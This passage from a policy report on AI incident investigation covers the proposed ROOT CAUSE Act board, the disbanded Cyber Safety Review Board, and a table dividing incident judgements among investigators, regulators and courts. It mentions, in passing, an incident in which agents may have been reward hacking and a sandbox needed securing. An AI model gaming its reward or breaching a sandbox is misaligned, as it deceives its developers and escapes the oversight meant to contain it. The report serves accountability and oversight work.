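The last recommendation, on making and checking fixes, addresses the weakness that the Washington collision exposed. An agency that required completion dates and checked the results could show whether a developer had kept its promises.

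The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in Congress on 18 November, would adopt part of this programme by creating a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement power and would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that a majority of the board's members would have to vote to open a case, under published criteria. These terms resemble the NTSB's, but the board would be less separate from the rest of government because it would sit inside CISA. It might also ignore incidents that are not major cyberattacks, such as a false police tip.

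The United States has already tried a similar board. The Department of Homeland Security set up a board to study major hacks, and the department's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) asked Congress to establish it by statute. Congress had not done so by January 2025, when the department dismissed the board's members during their investigation into Chinese hacking of telephone companies. A board with its own statute would be harder to stop this way.

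### Giving different questions to different judges

The five judgements described at the start of this report need different evidence and serve different purposes, so different judges can make them and no one has to have the final word on all five.

| Judgement | Who should contribute | Who should have the final word |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The developer and the affected organisations, each with their own logs | A public investigator |
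| Why the model did it | The developer's researchers, and outsiders who can re-run the model | A public investigator, who must reopen the question if new experiments contradict the answer |
| What type of failure it was | Anyone with enough of the records | Nobody; several judges should publish their classifications separately |
| How serious it was | Affected organisations on the damage; the developer and outside evaluators on what it suggests about the model | A regulator, when it has to decide whether to restrict the model or its testing |
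| Who is answerable | The developer, its contractors and the injured parties | A court |

The type of failure is the exception because little depends on settling it quickly. A regulator can order a developer to secure its sandbox before researchers agree on whether the agents were reward hacking. If one official body classified the failure, its decision might hide disagreement about the cause.

When the work is divided, a developer may have to answer the same questions several times, so agencies should share evidence and let one of them lead, as Arnold and Llerena propose. Investigators and courts may also reach different conclusions. An investigator could conclude that training was the main cause, while a court finds that the company had taken reasonable care. Both can be right, because a careful company can still cause an accident. If they disagree about a plain fact, such as whether staff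 saw an alert, whichever decides later should have to explain why.

The developer would also keep a good deal of power under this arrangement, because it usually sees the evidence first and a public investigator cannot open a case that nobody has noticed or reported. Reporting duties, protection for employees and logs held by outsiders would make incidents harder to miss. But OpenAI's on-call staff would still have decided whether to let the run continue on 27 June, and an outsider would have learned of their decision in time only if a rule had required the staff to report what they had found.
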